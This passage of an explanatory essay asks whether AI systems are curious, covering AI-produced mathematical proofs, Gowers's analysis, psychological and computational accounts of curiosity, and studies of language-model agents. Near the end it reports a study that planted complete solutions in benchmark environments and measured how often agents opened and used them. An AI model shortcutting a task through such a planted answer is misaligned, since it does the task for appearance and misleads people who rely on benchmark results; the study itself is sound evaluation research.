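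These results are enough to support premise 1, that some AI systems exceed humans in formal reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the systems are reliable, because companies announce successes. When OpenAI published its ten solutions in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without a result. First Proof did count failures. In June, the best system solved six or seven of its ten problems, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five. Those models are now old, but the later theorems came without a similar count of failures.

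### General-purpose models or specialist provers

If systems like the Lean-only prover had produced these theorems, we could call those systems narrow without assuming anything about curiosity or goals.

Many of these results came from general-purpose models. According to OpenAI, a general-purpose reasoning model produced the unit distance proof while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The company says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or equipped it with software for searching through proof strategies. It says the same of the system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. Claude, which contributed to the Jacobian and Riemann results, is also a general-purpose model. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, had already reported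 in May that many of the advances came from such models "without any special mathematical training". Their general training may still have included mathematics, with practice on a great many checkable problems.

Some of the systems were products that anyone could use. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, produced new results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. People also use models of this kind to draft letters, repair programs and summarise documents, whereas the Lean-only prover could not read such requests.

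Specialised systems mattered more for checking proofs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a system that translates research papers into Lean. It turned the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of code, while another such system, Aleph Prover, needed about 33,000. Both systems assumed two older theorems without proving them and verified the rest.

The software around the model complicates the division. Howlett explains that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro is really several models in one framework, and that a basic language model faced with an unsolved problem tends to give up or invent an answer. Developers use other models to check its work and push it to continue. The system that scored best on First Proof had the same ChatGPT model at its core, but when it got stuck it could consult a "council" that included Claude and Google's Gemini. The Navier–Stokes work used thousands of agents. Software built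 for mathematics can make a general model work as a specialist during a project without making the model itself less general.

So the comparison with a chess engine fails for most of these results. Someone who calls these models narrow has to mean either that their abilities are uneven or that they lack something that a broad range of skills doesn't provide. The first claim has some support within mathematics.

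### Gowers on the mathematics that models do well

Timothy Gowers first heard about the unit distance result in a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved the conjecture, and was relieved. In his contribution to the *Remarks*, he tries to explain why a disproof should have been a relief.

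Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k bits to write down, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. Ten bits of hints add about a thousand to the total and thirty bits add about a billion, so the length of the hints soon matters more than t. "Look for a counterexample" would seem to take one bit, as the alternative is to look for a proof. But hardly anyone believed the conjecture was false, so the hint would have been worth more than one bit to an expert. Even allowing for that, Gowers guessed that the hints for the unit distance problem were short, and he thought that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem of Erdős's would have needed much longer ones.

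By August Gowers had more cases to consider. In the post this report drew on earlier, he observed that in nearly all the most famous problems models had solved, the answer was a counterexample. He argues that a talent for statements of the form "there exists an object such that ..." doesn't explain this, because theorems can have that form too. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there exists a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes. Efim Gluskin proved that there exists a constant c such that, in every dimension n, some two spaces of a certain kind are at least cn apart. The two statements have nearly the same logical structure, but everyone calls Vinogradov's result a theorem and Gluskin's an example, because the difficulty lay in finding Gluskin's two spaces but not in finding Vinogradov's N. Proving a general statement also requires searching for things, such as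 a useful intermediate property or a stronger claim that is easier to prove by induction.

Gowers also does not accept that the models specialise in overturning what mathematicians believe. One of OpenAI's ten results was the first non-sofic group, an algebraic object whose existence had been in doubt. Gowers knew of few experts, if any, who strongly believed that no such group existed. He had once worked on another of the ten, a problem in Ramsey theory, in what turned out to be the right direction.

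His own explanation begins with the fact that models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. These strengths suit some ways of finding an example better than others.

| Way of finding an example | Gowers's expectation for models |
|---|---|
| Try standard examples one after another | Well suited |
| Combine standard examples by standard methods | No view given |
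| Leave parts of the object open, and fix them as the proof requires | Needs judgement |
| Try to prove the opposite, and study where the proof fails | Needs judgement |
| Guess, work out what went wrong, guess again | Needs judgement |
| Build the object in stages, meeting one requirement at each | Well suited |
| Pick an object at random, and show that it probably works | Usually well suited |
| Show that all but a few objects work | Well suited |

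Gowers uses the word "nose" for the ability to judge whether an approach is getting anywhere. This ability becomes more useful as the search gets deeper. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ routes, which is too many for any computer to try. A mathematician who can safely discard eight of the ten options at each step has about a million routes left to try.

His evidence that models lacked this judgement came partly from his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. It often reported that it had reduced a question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first, but less so after five reductions without visible progress. He also noticed that experts tended to be amazed by a new AI proof at first, then to conclude that a person would have found it with the right small hint. He saw two reasons why more training might not help. Published proofs leave out the false starts, so models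 learn little from them about which directions to abandon. And a system that can run a huge search has less need to learn to avoid one. He suggested that developers might try penalising dead ends during training, and thought models would probably overcome the limit quite soon.

The essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026), published the same month, similarly sorts the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

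### What the later results changed

Some of what followed fits Gowers's description. The Navier–Stokes answer is an example of a flow that breaks down, and 10,000 agents working for days is a large search. Exotic spheres are examples too, and one of the two routes to them followed a programme that people had already laid out.

In August Gowers could say that models' best theorems fell short of their best counterexamples, but the results about primes have since made that untrue. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an October proof of a weaker version of Riemann's hypothesis, in which the error in the prime estimate stays below a fixed power of x with an exponent below 1, but not necessarily close to one half. A proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. Both are universal statements, so nobody could have proved either by exhibiting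 one clever object.

This leaves open whether models can judge which approaches are worth pursuing. Gowers said he would be confident that they can if a model produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That solution used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and mathematicians then hurried to learn what else it could do. The Riemann proof can't yet be judged by this test, because its 17 million lines of code might have come from a long, poorly pruned search or from a short idea that a machine wrote out in full. The number of lines is little help in telling which, since two translations of the unit distance proof differed in length by a factor of more than two. Alpöge's guidance also makes it hard to tell whether the pruning reflected his judgement or the model's. The October proof may be a better case, because human experts have unpacked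 it and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

### Exploration inside a proof

Solving a hard formal problem requires exploration, because the solver doesn't know which approach will work and has to try some that fail. Defenders of the argument infer that formal tasks don't require exploration from Premise 2, which is that the solver is given the problem, the rules and the test of success.

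OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* shows what this looked like for one model, though it is an edited summary and the real process was presumably messier. The model first considers placing many copies of a good arrangement side by side, but finds that this dilutes the number of pairs relative to the number of points. Then it takes d arrows of length 1 and marks every point that can be reached by adding some of them together. This gives 2^d points and d · 2^(d−1) pairs (12 pairs for the eight points of a flattened cube), which is fewer than Erdős's grid gives when n is large. It concludes from these failures that many different arrows of length 1 must fit into a system generated by only a few basic steps.

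Further on, the model returns to the enormous size of the number systems involved, which it had treated as a nuisance, and considers whether that size could produce counterexamples. The successful construction did use number systems of growing size. The model also catches its own mistakes. Several pages later, it roughly estimates that one construction would yield about n^(2 − 2/r) pairs, where r is the number of basic steps. For large r this exceeds n^(4/3), an upper bound that mathematicians proved in 1984, so the model concludes that the estimate is wrong.

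This resembles the guessing, diagnosing and guessing again that Gowers later listed among the methods that need judgement. In May, after reading some of the model's reasoning, he wrote that he saw no obvious sign that it searched much less efficiently than people do. Shankar, who also studied the reasoning, noticed that the model spent most of its effort trying to refute a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. It passed quickly over many ideas until it reached the decisive one, which it worked out methodically.

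The search also had to continue without early signs of success. Will Sawin explains in the *Remarks* that the natural generalisation of Erdős's construction takes more and more points in one larger number system. Every such system gives the same bound Erdős found, so there is no sign that changing the system will help. The bound improves only if the systems themselves grow without limit. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, thought of using growing systems but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a lot of time. He suggests that AI may have an edge because it can pursue such approaches for longer without being overwhelmed. If exploration means putting in effort without early reward to find something out, this was a clear case of it.

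Finding a proof still differs from investigating the unlabelled box in the workshop. In a proof, the solver knows what each step will yield because the rules of inference determine it. It has to find a sequence of steps that reaches the goal. With the box, the model doesn't know what each action will do. It has to pull the lever and watch the lamps, because it can't work out the result by reasoning alone. Mistakes are also easier to undo in a proof. A solver can abandon a failed line of attack and return to exactly where it was, but pulling a lever may jam it or permanently change the box.

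This contrast is weaker for a reasoner with limited time, who may have to discover the structure of a hard problem by trying things, much as with the box. The axioms always determined whether large number systems would help with unit distances, yet for 80 years nobody knew, and the way to find out was to try. Noticing why an attempt failed and revising the guess are useful in both cases, so the unit distance transcript is some evidence of a skill that could carry over. But the evidence is indirect, because the model never had to discover a rule by acting. It already knew the rules for every step, and its errors were errors of reasoning, which it could correct by reasoning further.

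Premise 2 is therefore true as worded, but it supports less than the argument needs. OpenAI gave the model Erdős's question, the rules were those of mathematics, and a valid proof counted as success. Nobody told the model whether to prove or refute the conjecture, which branch of mathematics to use, or when to give up on an idea. Finding a hard proof can require much exploration, but the solver does not have to discover the rules along the way.

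## What curiosity is and how it is computed

Curiosity matters most where the rules are unknown, unlike in a proof. Psychologists first described it as a drive in animals and people, and computer scientists later defined it as a number that a program can calculate.

### Berlyne's account

In the 1930s and 1940s, many psychologists believed that behaviour served needs such as eating, reproducing and avoiding injury. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, studied behaviour that didn't fit this view. *Curiosidad y Exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of his 1966 article, describes monkeys that worked for up to 19 hours to open a door and see into the next room.

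Berlyne defined curiosity as a "condition of discomfort, due to inadequacy of information", as quoted in *Piquing Curiosity*, a paper on déjà vu. This discomfort leads to specific exploration, a search for the particular missing information. He distinguished it from diversive exploration, in which an animal, often a bored one, looks for any source of novelty or variety. He classed the monkeys' exploration as diversive and thought that something other than curiosity drove it.

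One of his experiments separates the two. People saw a simple pattern and a complex one, then chose which to see again. After viewing them for a second or less, they tended to choose the complex pattern, presumably because they hadn't finished taking it in. After three seconds or more, they tended to choose the simple one, perhaps because they found it more pleasant.

Berlyne suspected that curiosity comes from conflict between incompatible responses, such as two rival answers to a question. To test this, he showed people literary quotations with two or three possible authors. A number beside each name supposedly gave how many of 100 teachers had chosen it. People were more curious when there were three names instead of two, and when the teachers' votes were more evenly split. Both changes increase entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Its formula is H = −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is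 the probability of each answer. A 90–10 split between two authors gives 0.47 bits of entropy, an even split gives 1 bit, and three equally likely authors give 1.58.

If entropy were all that mattered, people would be most curious about subjects they knew nothing about. But when Berlyne offered people questions about invertebrates, they were most curious about the more familiar animals. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, write his theory as

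curiosity ∝ (average strength of the competing responses) × H.

They give the example of someone asked to name the hottest planet. The strengths used here are invented. A person who knows nothing might consider all eight planets at a strength of 0.05 each, and multiplying strength by uncertainty gives 0.05 × 3 bits = 0.15. Someone hesitating between Venus and Mercury, at 0.8 each, gets 0.8 × 1 bit = 0.8. An astronomer who thinks only of Venus has no uncertainty and gets 0. Curiosity is therefore highest at a middling level of knowledge. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) describes the same pattern in a study of trivia questions. People were most curious when they had some idea of the answer but weren't sure, and some paid to learn it immediately even though it was free after the session.

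Berlyne's definition includes a feeling, discomfort. The computational definitions leave feeling out and describe a mechanism.

### Reward for prediction error

The first of these definitions dates from 1990. In Schmidhuber (2005), *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber recalls how his early system worked. One part, the world model, predicted what the agent would observe next. Another part, the controller, chose the actions and learned by reinforcement. The controller's curiosity reward grew with the world model's error. In the simplest form,

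reward = (observation − prediction)².

The controller takes actions with surprising results more often. The world model learns from those results, so its error falls and the reward gradually disappears. The controller then shifts to actions whose results are still surprising. A programmer can add this reward to any reward from the environment, or use it alone.

The scheme assumes that the world model will improve wherever its error is high. This assumption fails when the environment contains randomness, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. Suppose an agent can look at either a screen that shows the results of fair coin flips, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, or a machine that shows a 1 or a 0 according to a hidden rule. The best possible prediction for the screen is always 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 at every look. The world model also begins with 0.5 for the machine, but as it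 learns the rule, it gives the correct result a probability of 0.6, then 0.8, then 1. Its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16, 0.04 and 0.

An agent rewarded for its errors has no reason at first to prefer the screen or the machine. After one look at each, the reward is 0.25 for the screen and 0.16 for the machine, and the gap keeps growing. The agent ends up watching coin flips indefinitely, even though a few more looks would have been enough to understand the machine completely.

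### Reward for learning progress

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described this defect and proposed a remedy. He defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment" and rewarded the controller for the improvement:

reward = error before learning − error after learning.

The controller maximises the expected sum of these rewards over time, and gives later ones less weight. The two objects now look quite different.

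| Look | Error on screen | Error on machine | Progress on screen | Progress on machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

After looking at each object twice, this agent watches the machine. After the fourth look, the agent has nothing more to learn from the machine, so it has a reason to leave both objects and try something else.

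Schmidhuber tested the idea in an artificial world with 100 states, which reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. A separate network estimated how reliable the world model's predictions were, and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate. The prediction error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times as fast as it did for an agent that explored at random. Random exploration is a weak baseline, but the gain came about as the theory predicts, because the agent concentrated on states where its predictions could still improve.

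Real measurements of progress are noisier than those in the table. Suppose the world model slightly overestimates heads and predicts 0.6 for the coin. Its squared error is 0.36 after tails and 0.16 after heads, so whenever heads follows tails, the agent seems to have made progress of 0.20. Averaging over many flips would remove this false progress, but it takes time and data. Ten and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between noisy comparisons over short intervals and slow comparisons over long ones.

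This measure also counts only past progress. If the machine's rule became clear only at the fourth look, the errors might be 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. An agent that relied on this measure alone could give up after the second or third look, because until then the machine would seem as unlearnable as the screen.

### Expected information gain

A forward-looking agent can ask, before it acts, how much the result is likely to teach. Statisticians had a measure for this from 1956. Write θ for the hidden facts that determine how the environment behaves, h for what the agent has seen so far and s for the next observation. The expected information gain is

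I(s; θ | h) = H(θ | h) − E[H(θ | h, s)],

which is the agent's present uncertainty about θ minus the uncertainty it expects to have after the observation. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove how this relates to the earlier reward for error. They measure error as surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. For an agent that updates its beliefs correctly,

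expected surprisal = expected information gain + noise,

where the noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew θ. A reward for surprise pays for both terms, and the noisy TV problem comes from the second. Three objects show how the terms separate.

| Object | Expected surprisal | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| A machine with two equally likely rules, which predict opposite results | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
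| A coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.50 bits |

On the first look, the known coin and the machine are equally surprising, but only the machine is informative. The doubtful coin is worth flipping a few times, even though its results are partly random, because they help show which kind of coin it is. An agent that seeks information gain can also keep looking at the late-breaking machine if it knows that the fourth look should settle the matter.

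The computation is the difficult part because the agent needs a list of the ways the world might work, a probability for each, and a method of revising those probabilities after every possible observation. This is easy with two possible rules, but no exact method can do it in most rich environments.

Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a shortcut in sequence models, which include language models, because these can improve their predictions from context alone. Their reward compares how well the model predicts later observations when the current one is visible in its context and when it is masked. If masking the observation makes those predictions worse, the observation was useful.

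They prove that neither this reward nor any other that uses a limited number of such predictions can match information gain in every environment. An observation can help to predict the next one without teaching anything about the rules. For example, an open door will probably still be open a moment later. When the result of an experiment depends only on the chosen action, not on the current state, the reward no longer includes this kind of predictability, and it approaches information gain as the sequence gets longer. In their tests in such settings, agents trained with this reward collected data well.

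Amayuelas and colleagues draw on this whole tradition to set four conditions that a curious language-model agent must meet, and a fifth for agents that must choose what to investigate. They accept prediction error, learning progress or information gain as the quantity that guides an agent's actions.

### What curiosity rewards achieved in games

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues went back to prediction error because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They tried to remove the noise by changing what the agent predicts.

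Their example is an agent that watches leaves moving in a breeze. If it has to predict every pixel, the leaves will surprise it forever. So they first trained a network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. Leaves don't help with that task, so the network has no incentive to represent them. A second network then predicts the next image in terms of the features that the first one has learned, and the reward is

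r = (η/2) · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

where η sets the size of the reward and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists of features.

This filter works against randomness that the agent cannot influence, but it may fail if the agent's own action causes the randomness. Suppose a lever flips a coin. A change in the coin is good evidence that the agent pulled the lever, so training encourages the first network to represent the coin, even though the result of the flip stays unpredictable.

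One test used a maze of nine rooms in VizDoom, a research version of the game *Doom*. The agent received a single reward, for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. It scored 0 percent without the curiosity reward and 100 percent with it. The curious agent still scored 100 percent when white noise covered 40 percent of its view. An earlier method that rewarded information gain averaged 46.1 percent, though with a different learning algorithm. From a starting point 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66 percent of runs and the agent without curiosity never did. Pathak and colleagues ran each method only three times, so the 66 percent is probably two runs out of three.

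They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying cut it off from new scenery. Crossing a pit 38 percent of the way through takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent never managed it, so it never received any reward for what lay beyond. An agent that had learned on the first level got worse with further training on the third, because it reached a point it could not pass and everything before that point had become predictable, which left it with almost no reward.

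*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) addresses exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. A simple way to encourage exploration is to give an agent a bonus of 1/√n for its nth visit to a state, but this game has so many possible images that an agent sees most of them at most once. Burda and colleagues therefore needed a measure of novelty that would treat an image as familiar if the agent had seen similar ones.

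They started with a network whose weights they set at random and never changed. It turns each image into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the agent has seen, and its error is the agent's reward. The error is small for images like those the second network has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. The same image always produces the same numbers, so the second network does not have to predict anything random. On the coin-flip screen, it would soon learn the images for heads and tails, and the reward would disappear. This solves the noisy TV problem for a screen with two images, but a screen that never repeated itself could keep the reward going for longer.

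The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the game's first level, while the best earlier methods without special help had found about half. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, it was also the first to beat the average human score without studying demonstrations or reading the game's internal state. When they switched off the game's reward, the agent still found 21 rooms in one run and reached a best score of 6,700 points in four runs out of five. Most of their experiments used 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. This is a poor result by Chollet's standard, which is how efficiently a system acquires skill.

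Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore soon afterwards, and it got much further in the same game without rewarding prediction error. The program kept a list of places it had reached, restored a saved game at one of them and explored from there. This made mistakes easy to undo, as they are in a proof but in few real environments.

Pathak's and Burda's agents had the kind of curiosity mechanism that Amayuelas and colleagues care about, one that favoured actions for the novelty of their results. They were also narrow by every definition, because each could play only the games it had trained on. A curiosity reward is therefore not enough to make a system general, whether or not generality requires one.

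### Exploring as a means to reward

An agent can explore without any curiosity reward. Suppose lever A always pays 0.5, while lever B either always pays 1, with probability 0.4, or always pays 0. The agent's only goal is to maximize its total payment.

With one pull, A is better, because it pays 0.5 and B pays 0.4 on average. With ten pulls, the agent should try B first. If B is good, which happens with probability 0.4, the agent keeps pulling it and earns 10. If B is bad, the agent has wasted one pull and earns 4.5 from the other nine pulls of A. On average it earns

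0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7,

compared with 5 for pulling A every time. The difference of 1.7 is what the chance to find out about B is worth. Trying B first already pays with two pulls, where it earns 1.1 on average against 1.0.

Even very simple animals explore in a way that fits this logic. Kidd and Hayden describe how the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, searches nearby for about 15 minutes on a new patch, then sets off in a new direction. This strategy brings in more food over time than following scents, and they say a network of three neurons could plausibly control it.

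Kidd and Hayden report a common view that curiosity, in the strict sense, is a desire for information that does not depend on such a payoff. When there is only a single pull, an agent that cares only about reward will pull A, because it will have no chance to use what it learns about B. An agent that also values information may pull B. The result would resolve 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so B is the better choice for this agent if it values each bit at more than about 0.10. In the workshop, a model that examines the strange box because its owner has asked about it is exploring as a means to an end. A model that pulled the lever when the answer could not affect its reward would be better evidence of curiosity.

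People appear to do both. In experiments with several levers or images that pay out at different rates, they explore more when they have more choices left to make, which matches the calculation. They also favour images they haven't seen before, even when novelty doesn't affect the payment.

Kidd and Hayden warn that an observer often can't tell the two motives apart. A monkey that works for a view of its surroundings may expect to see something useful. Evolution may also have favoured animals that seek information in most situations, because information is so often useful. Kidd and Hayden prefer to define curiosity as a drive for information, whatever the source of that drive. By that definition, the agent that tries lever B for the money might count as curious. Anyone who claims that AI systems lack curiosity therefore needs to say whether exploring for a reward counts as curiosity.

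### What a taste for information adds

The calculation for the levers required knowing what each lever might pay, how likely B was to be good, and how many pulls remained. An agent in an unfamiliar place often knows none of these things.

Rare rewards cause a further problem. If a reward comes only after ten correct moves in a row, with four options at each move, an agent that acts at random will find it about once in a million attempts. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the agent learns nothing from reinforcement learning. The same happens when a proof checker rejects all of a model's attempts. A curiosity reward can give the agent credit for each new place it reaches along the way, which turns one very long search into a series of short ones. This is how the agents in VizDoom and *Montezuma's Revenge* got as far as they did.

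Information can also help with goals that nobody has set yet. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent in one maze with curiosity as its only reward, then had it learn to find a vest in a different maze with different wall textures. It learned faster and reached a higher score than a curious agent that started from scratch in the new maze. The first agent had learned to move along corridors and between rooms before it was given a goal. Choosing a goal is a further ability, and Ten and colleagues point out that the theories they review assume a known set of tasks and don't explain how a learner invents new ones.

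Curiosity also has drawbacks. It can keep an agent watching a noisy screen or draw it away from work it already knows how to do. Schmidhuber noted in 2005 that an ideal learner could in principle work out whether curiosity helps in a given environment and act accordingly. His own systems assumed that building a model of the world was worthwhile. On this view, a curiosity reward substitutes for a calculation that real agents usually can't carry out, and an agent that could estimate the value of information well enough in some other way would need the reward less.

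## Whether language-model agents are curious

Pathak and Burda trained their game-playing programs with a curiosity reward. Most language-model agents have no such reward, so any curiosity they have must come from somewhere else. Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and colleagues argued in November 2026 that current agents lack curiosity and explore only through random sampling.

### Five conditions

They list the conditions a curious agent must meet. Their example of the new material, with some invented detail, illustrates these conditions. Suppose the material sometimes conducts electricity, and the agent thinks either heat or pressure is the cause. Heating and pressing a sample together would not show which, because both hypotheses predict that the sample will conduct. Heating the sample without pressing it would, because only the heat hypothesis predicts that it will conduct.

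| Condition | With the new material | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts each experiment's result under each hypothesis | Compare its predictions with the results |
| Update from interaction | Heating alone does nothing, so it drops the heat hypothesis | Its errors on new cases fall by more than those of an agent that saw no results |
| Act to learn | It heats the sample alone because that separates the hypotheses | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, until someone removes the signal behind the preference |
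| Retain the improvement | It still relies on the pressure hypothesis after the results have left its context | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing its stored memory too |
| Choose what to investigate | It decides for itself that conductivity is worth studying | None |

The agent's predictions must be about how the world responds, so its uncertainty about what it will write next does not count. An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject someone else has set, and one that also picks its own subject has open-ended curiosity.

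Amayuelas and colleagues find that several well-known systems fall short of curiosity. A training method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration gives a language model a bonus for answers it rates as improbable. For the new material, the method would reward an unusual sentence about conductivity whether or not any experiment supported it. Reflexion stores notes on past failures and Voyager builds a library of working programs, but neither scores predictions about the environment, so neither can use such scores to choose what to do next. The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve choose their own subgoals, within problems that people define.

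Three systems come close to curiosity. WorldLLM keeps a set of plain-language hypotheses about how an environment responds, revises them as results arrive, and uses a curiosity reward to choose actions. Prediction error worked better as that reward than learning progress, which was hard to estimate. SENSEI trains a model of its world and explores where that model is uncertain. AutoDiscovery measures a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards changes in that belief. All three still depend on people for the range of hypotheses, the idea of what is interesting, or the data.

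WorldLLM matters most for the argument because Amayuelas and colleagues say it meets the first four conditions without changing the language model's weights. Fixed weights therefore can't explain why an agent lacks curiosity, and the dispute is about how the agent chooses its actions.

### Systems with hidden workings

Amayuelas and colleagues concede that where computation is hidden, curiosity is only undemonstrated. They say this does not affect these verdicts, which follow from designs that the systems' makers have published. But in both Reflexion and Voyager, a language model chooses the actions. The published designs show no separate part for scoring predictions, yet the model's weights might do something equivalent. By their own rule, the verdict on any agent of this kind should be "not demonstrated", and their general claim about current agents is stronger than that.

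In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that moved around grid worlds described in text. They estimated the agents' beliefs from both the agents' reports and their internal representations. Task-relevant information was often present more reliably than the agents' moves suggested. An action that looks incurious may therefore not reveal everything the model has computed, though this is not evidence that the model is curious.

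The proposed tests could narrow the gap, though Amayuelas and colleagues do not report running them. In the test for acting to learn, for example, an agent might have one pull left and two levers to choose from. Lever B gives a reward of either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, with equal odds. Lever C gives 1 or 0 by a fair coin flip at each pull. The two are equally good and equally risky for a single pull, but only a pull of B reveals what later pulls would give. An agent that reliably prefers B, even though it has no further pulls in which to use what it learns, is behaving curiously. The other half of the test is harder because it involves switching off the signal that produces the preference, and nobody knows where that signal is in a system with hidden workings.

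### Learning within the context

The best reply to the sampling argument starts from the fact that a model's predictions improve as its context fills. Some researchers interpret this improvement, called in-context learning, as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model behaves as if it were weighing the processes that could have produced the text so far. On that view, the model already has a picture of its environment and revises it with each observation.

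Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy their conditions on predicting and updating, but argue that their other conditions are still not met. Better predictions do not by themselves make the agent pick the action that would improve them most, and the improvement is lost once the observations that produced it are gone. (Whether an agent's memory can outlast its context is a separate question.) They add that no change of prompt or sampling method can fix either failure.

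That claim seems too strong when applied to the choice of actions. Someone could tell a model to list its hypotheses, predict each experiment's result under every one, and run the experiment that best separates them. A model that did so competently would be acting to learn, though this would not show that it tends to do so unasked.

Elmoznino and colleagues had tested part of the idea in June. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences of random actions and their results from many environments of one type, then froze its weights. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate network, the policy, to choose actions, and calculated its reward from the frozen transformer's predictions. They compared their own reward, which was higher for observations that improved later predictions, with rewards for surprise and for learning progress.

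In one environment, the policy chose points on a square at which to measure the height of an unknown surface. Measurements were very noisy on some tiles of a checkerboard and accurate on others. The policy rewarded for surprise chose the noisy tiles. Its reward rose during training while the quality of its data fell, until it did worse than choosing points at random. Policies trained on the other two rewards did as well as one trained directly on the score used to measure success.

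The second environment was Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden sequence of coloured pegs and learns how many are right. Training on any of the three rewards worked about as well as training on the task itself. Then the researchers picked one colour in each game and made any guessed peg of that colour change to a random colour before the guess was scored. The policy trained on surprise again did worse than random play, while the other two rewards still worked well. The results were similar in Alchemy, where the policy had to discover how potions transform stones.

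In all three environments, the result of one experiment doesn't affect the next. Where results carry over, rewards of this kind no longer match information gain, as explained earlier, and Elmoznino and colleagues could not in general calculate learning progress from the transformer's predictions. Their method calculates how probable the latest result would now be if the policy repeated its action, which makes sense in Mastermind but not for a box whose lever has just jammed. They ran no experiments in such environments, so it is unknown how much the mismatch would hurt in practice.

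The result supports the reply in one respect, since it shows that in-context learning can supply the signal a curious agent needs. But these transformers had trained on the same type of environment they faced, and the policy sought information only because it was rewarded for doing so. Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that large language models are often badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities don't match how uncertain they ought to be. A curiosity reward based on bad probabilities could lead an agent to explore the wrong places.

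### Solutions planted in the environment

In April 2026, Engländer and colleagues studied what language-model agents do when they come across something useful that they were not looking for. They planted complete solutions in three sets of test tasks. In Terminal-Bench, where agents do jobs by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Verified, where they fix real software faults, the researchers left a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday chores in simulated apps such as email and payments, they added a "solution" command to the list of apps.

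A solution counted as found when it appeared in the output the agent received, and as used when the agent issued any command that referred to it, even if the command only opened the file. The agents had ten attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each agent found and used the solution. The version of Cohere's model Command A Reasoning tested here had extra training on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

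| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | found 81, used 37 | found 79, used 50 | found 80, used 50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | found 98, used 17 | found 53, used 6 | found 94, used 15 |
| AppWorld | found 98, used 0.5 | found 100, used 0.3 | found 91, used 6 |

The gap between finding a solution and using it is large on AppWorld, but finding the solution there took no exploration, because the instructions told agents to start by running the help command that listed it. On Terminal-Bench the gap is smaller than the paper's summary implies. Engländer and colleagues write that agents ignore discovered solutions in most runs, but by their own figures GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning used about 63 percent of the ones they found there. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared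 with 5.3 percent on AppWorld.

Several things changed how often agents used what they found:

- **Reasoning effort.** At low, medium and high settings, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11, 28 and 37 percent of Terminal-Bench runs. On SWE-Bench the figures were 0.8, 5.3 and 17.4 percent. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero throughout.
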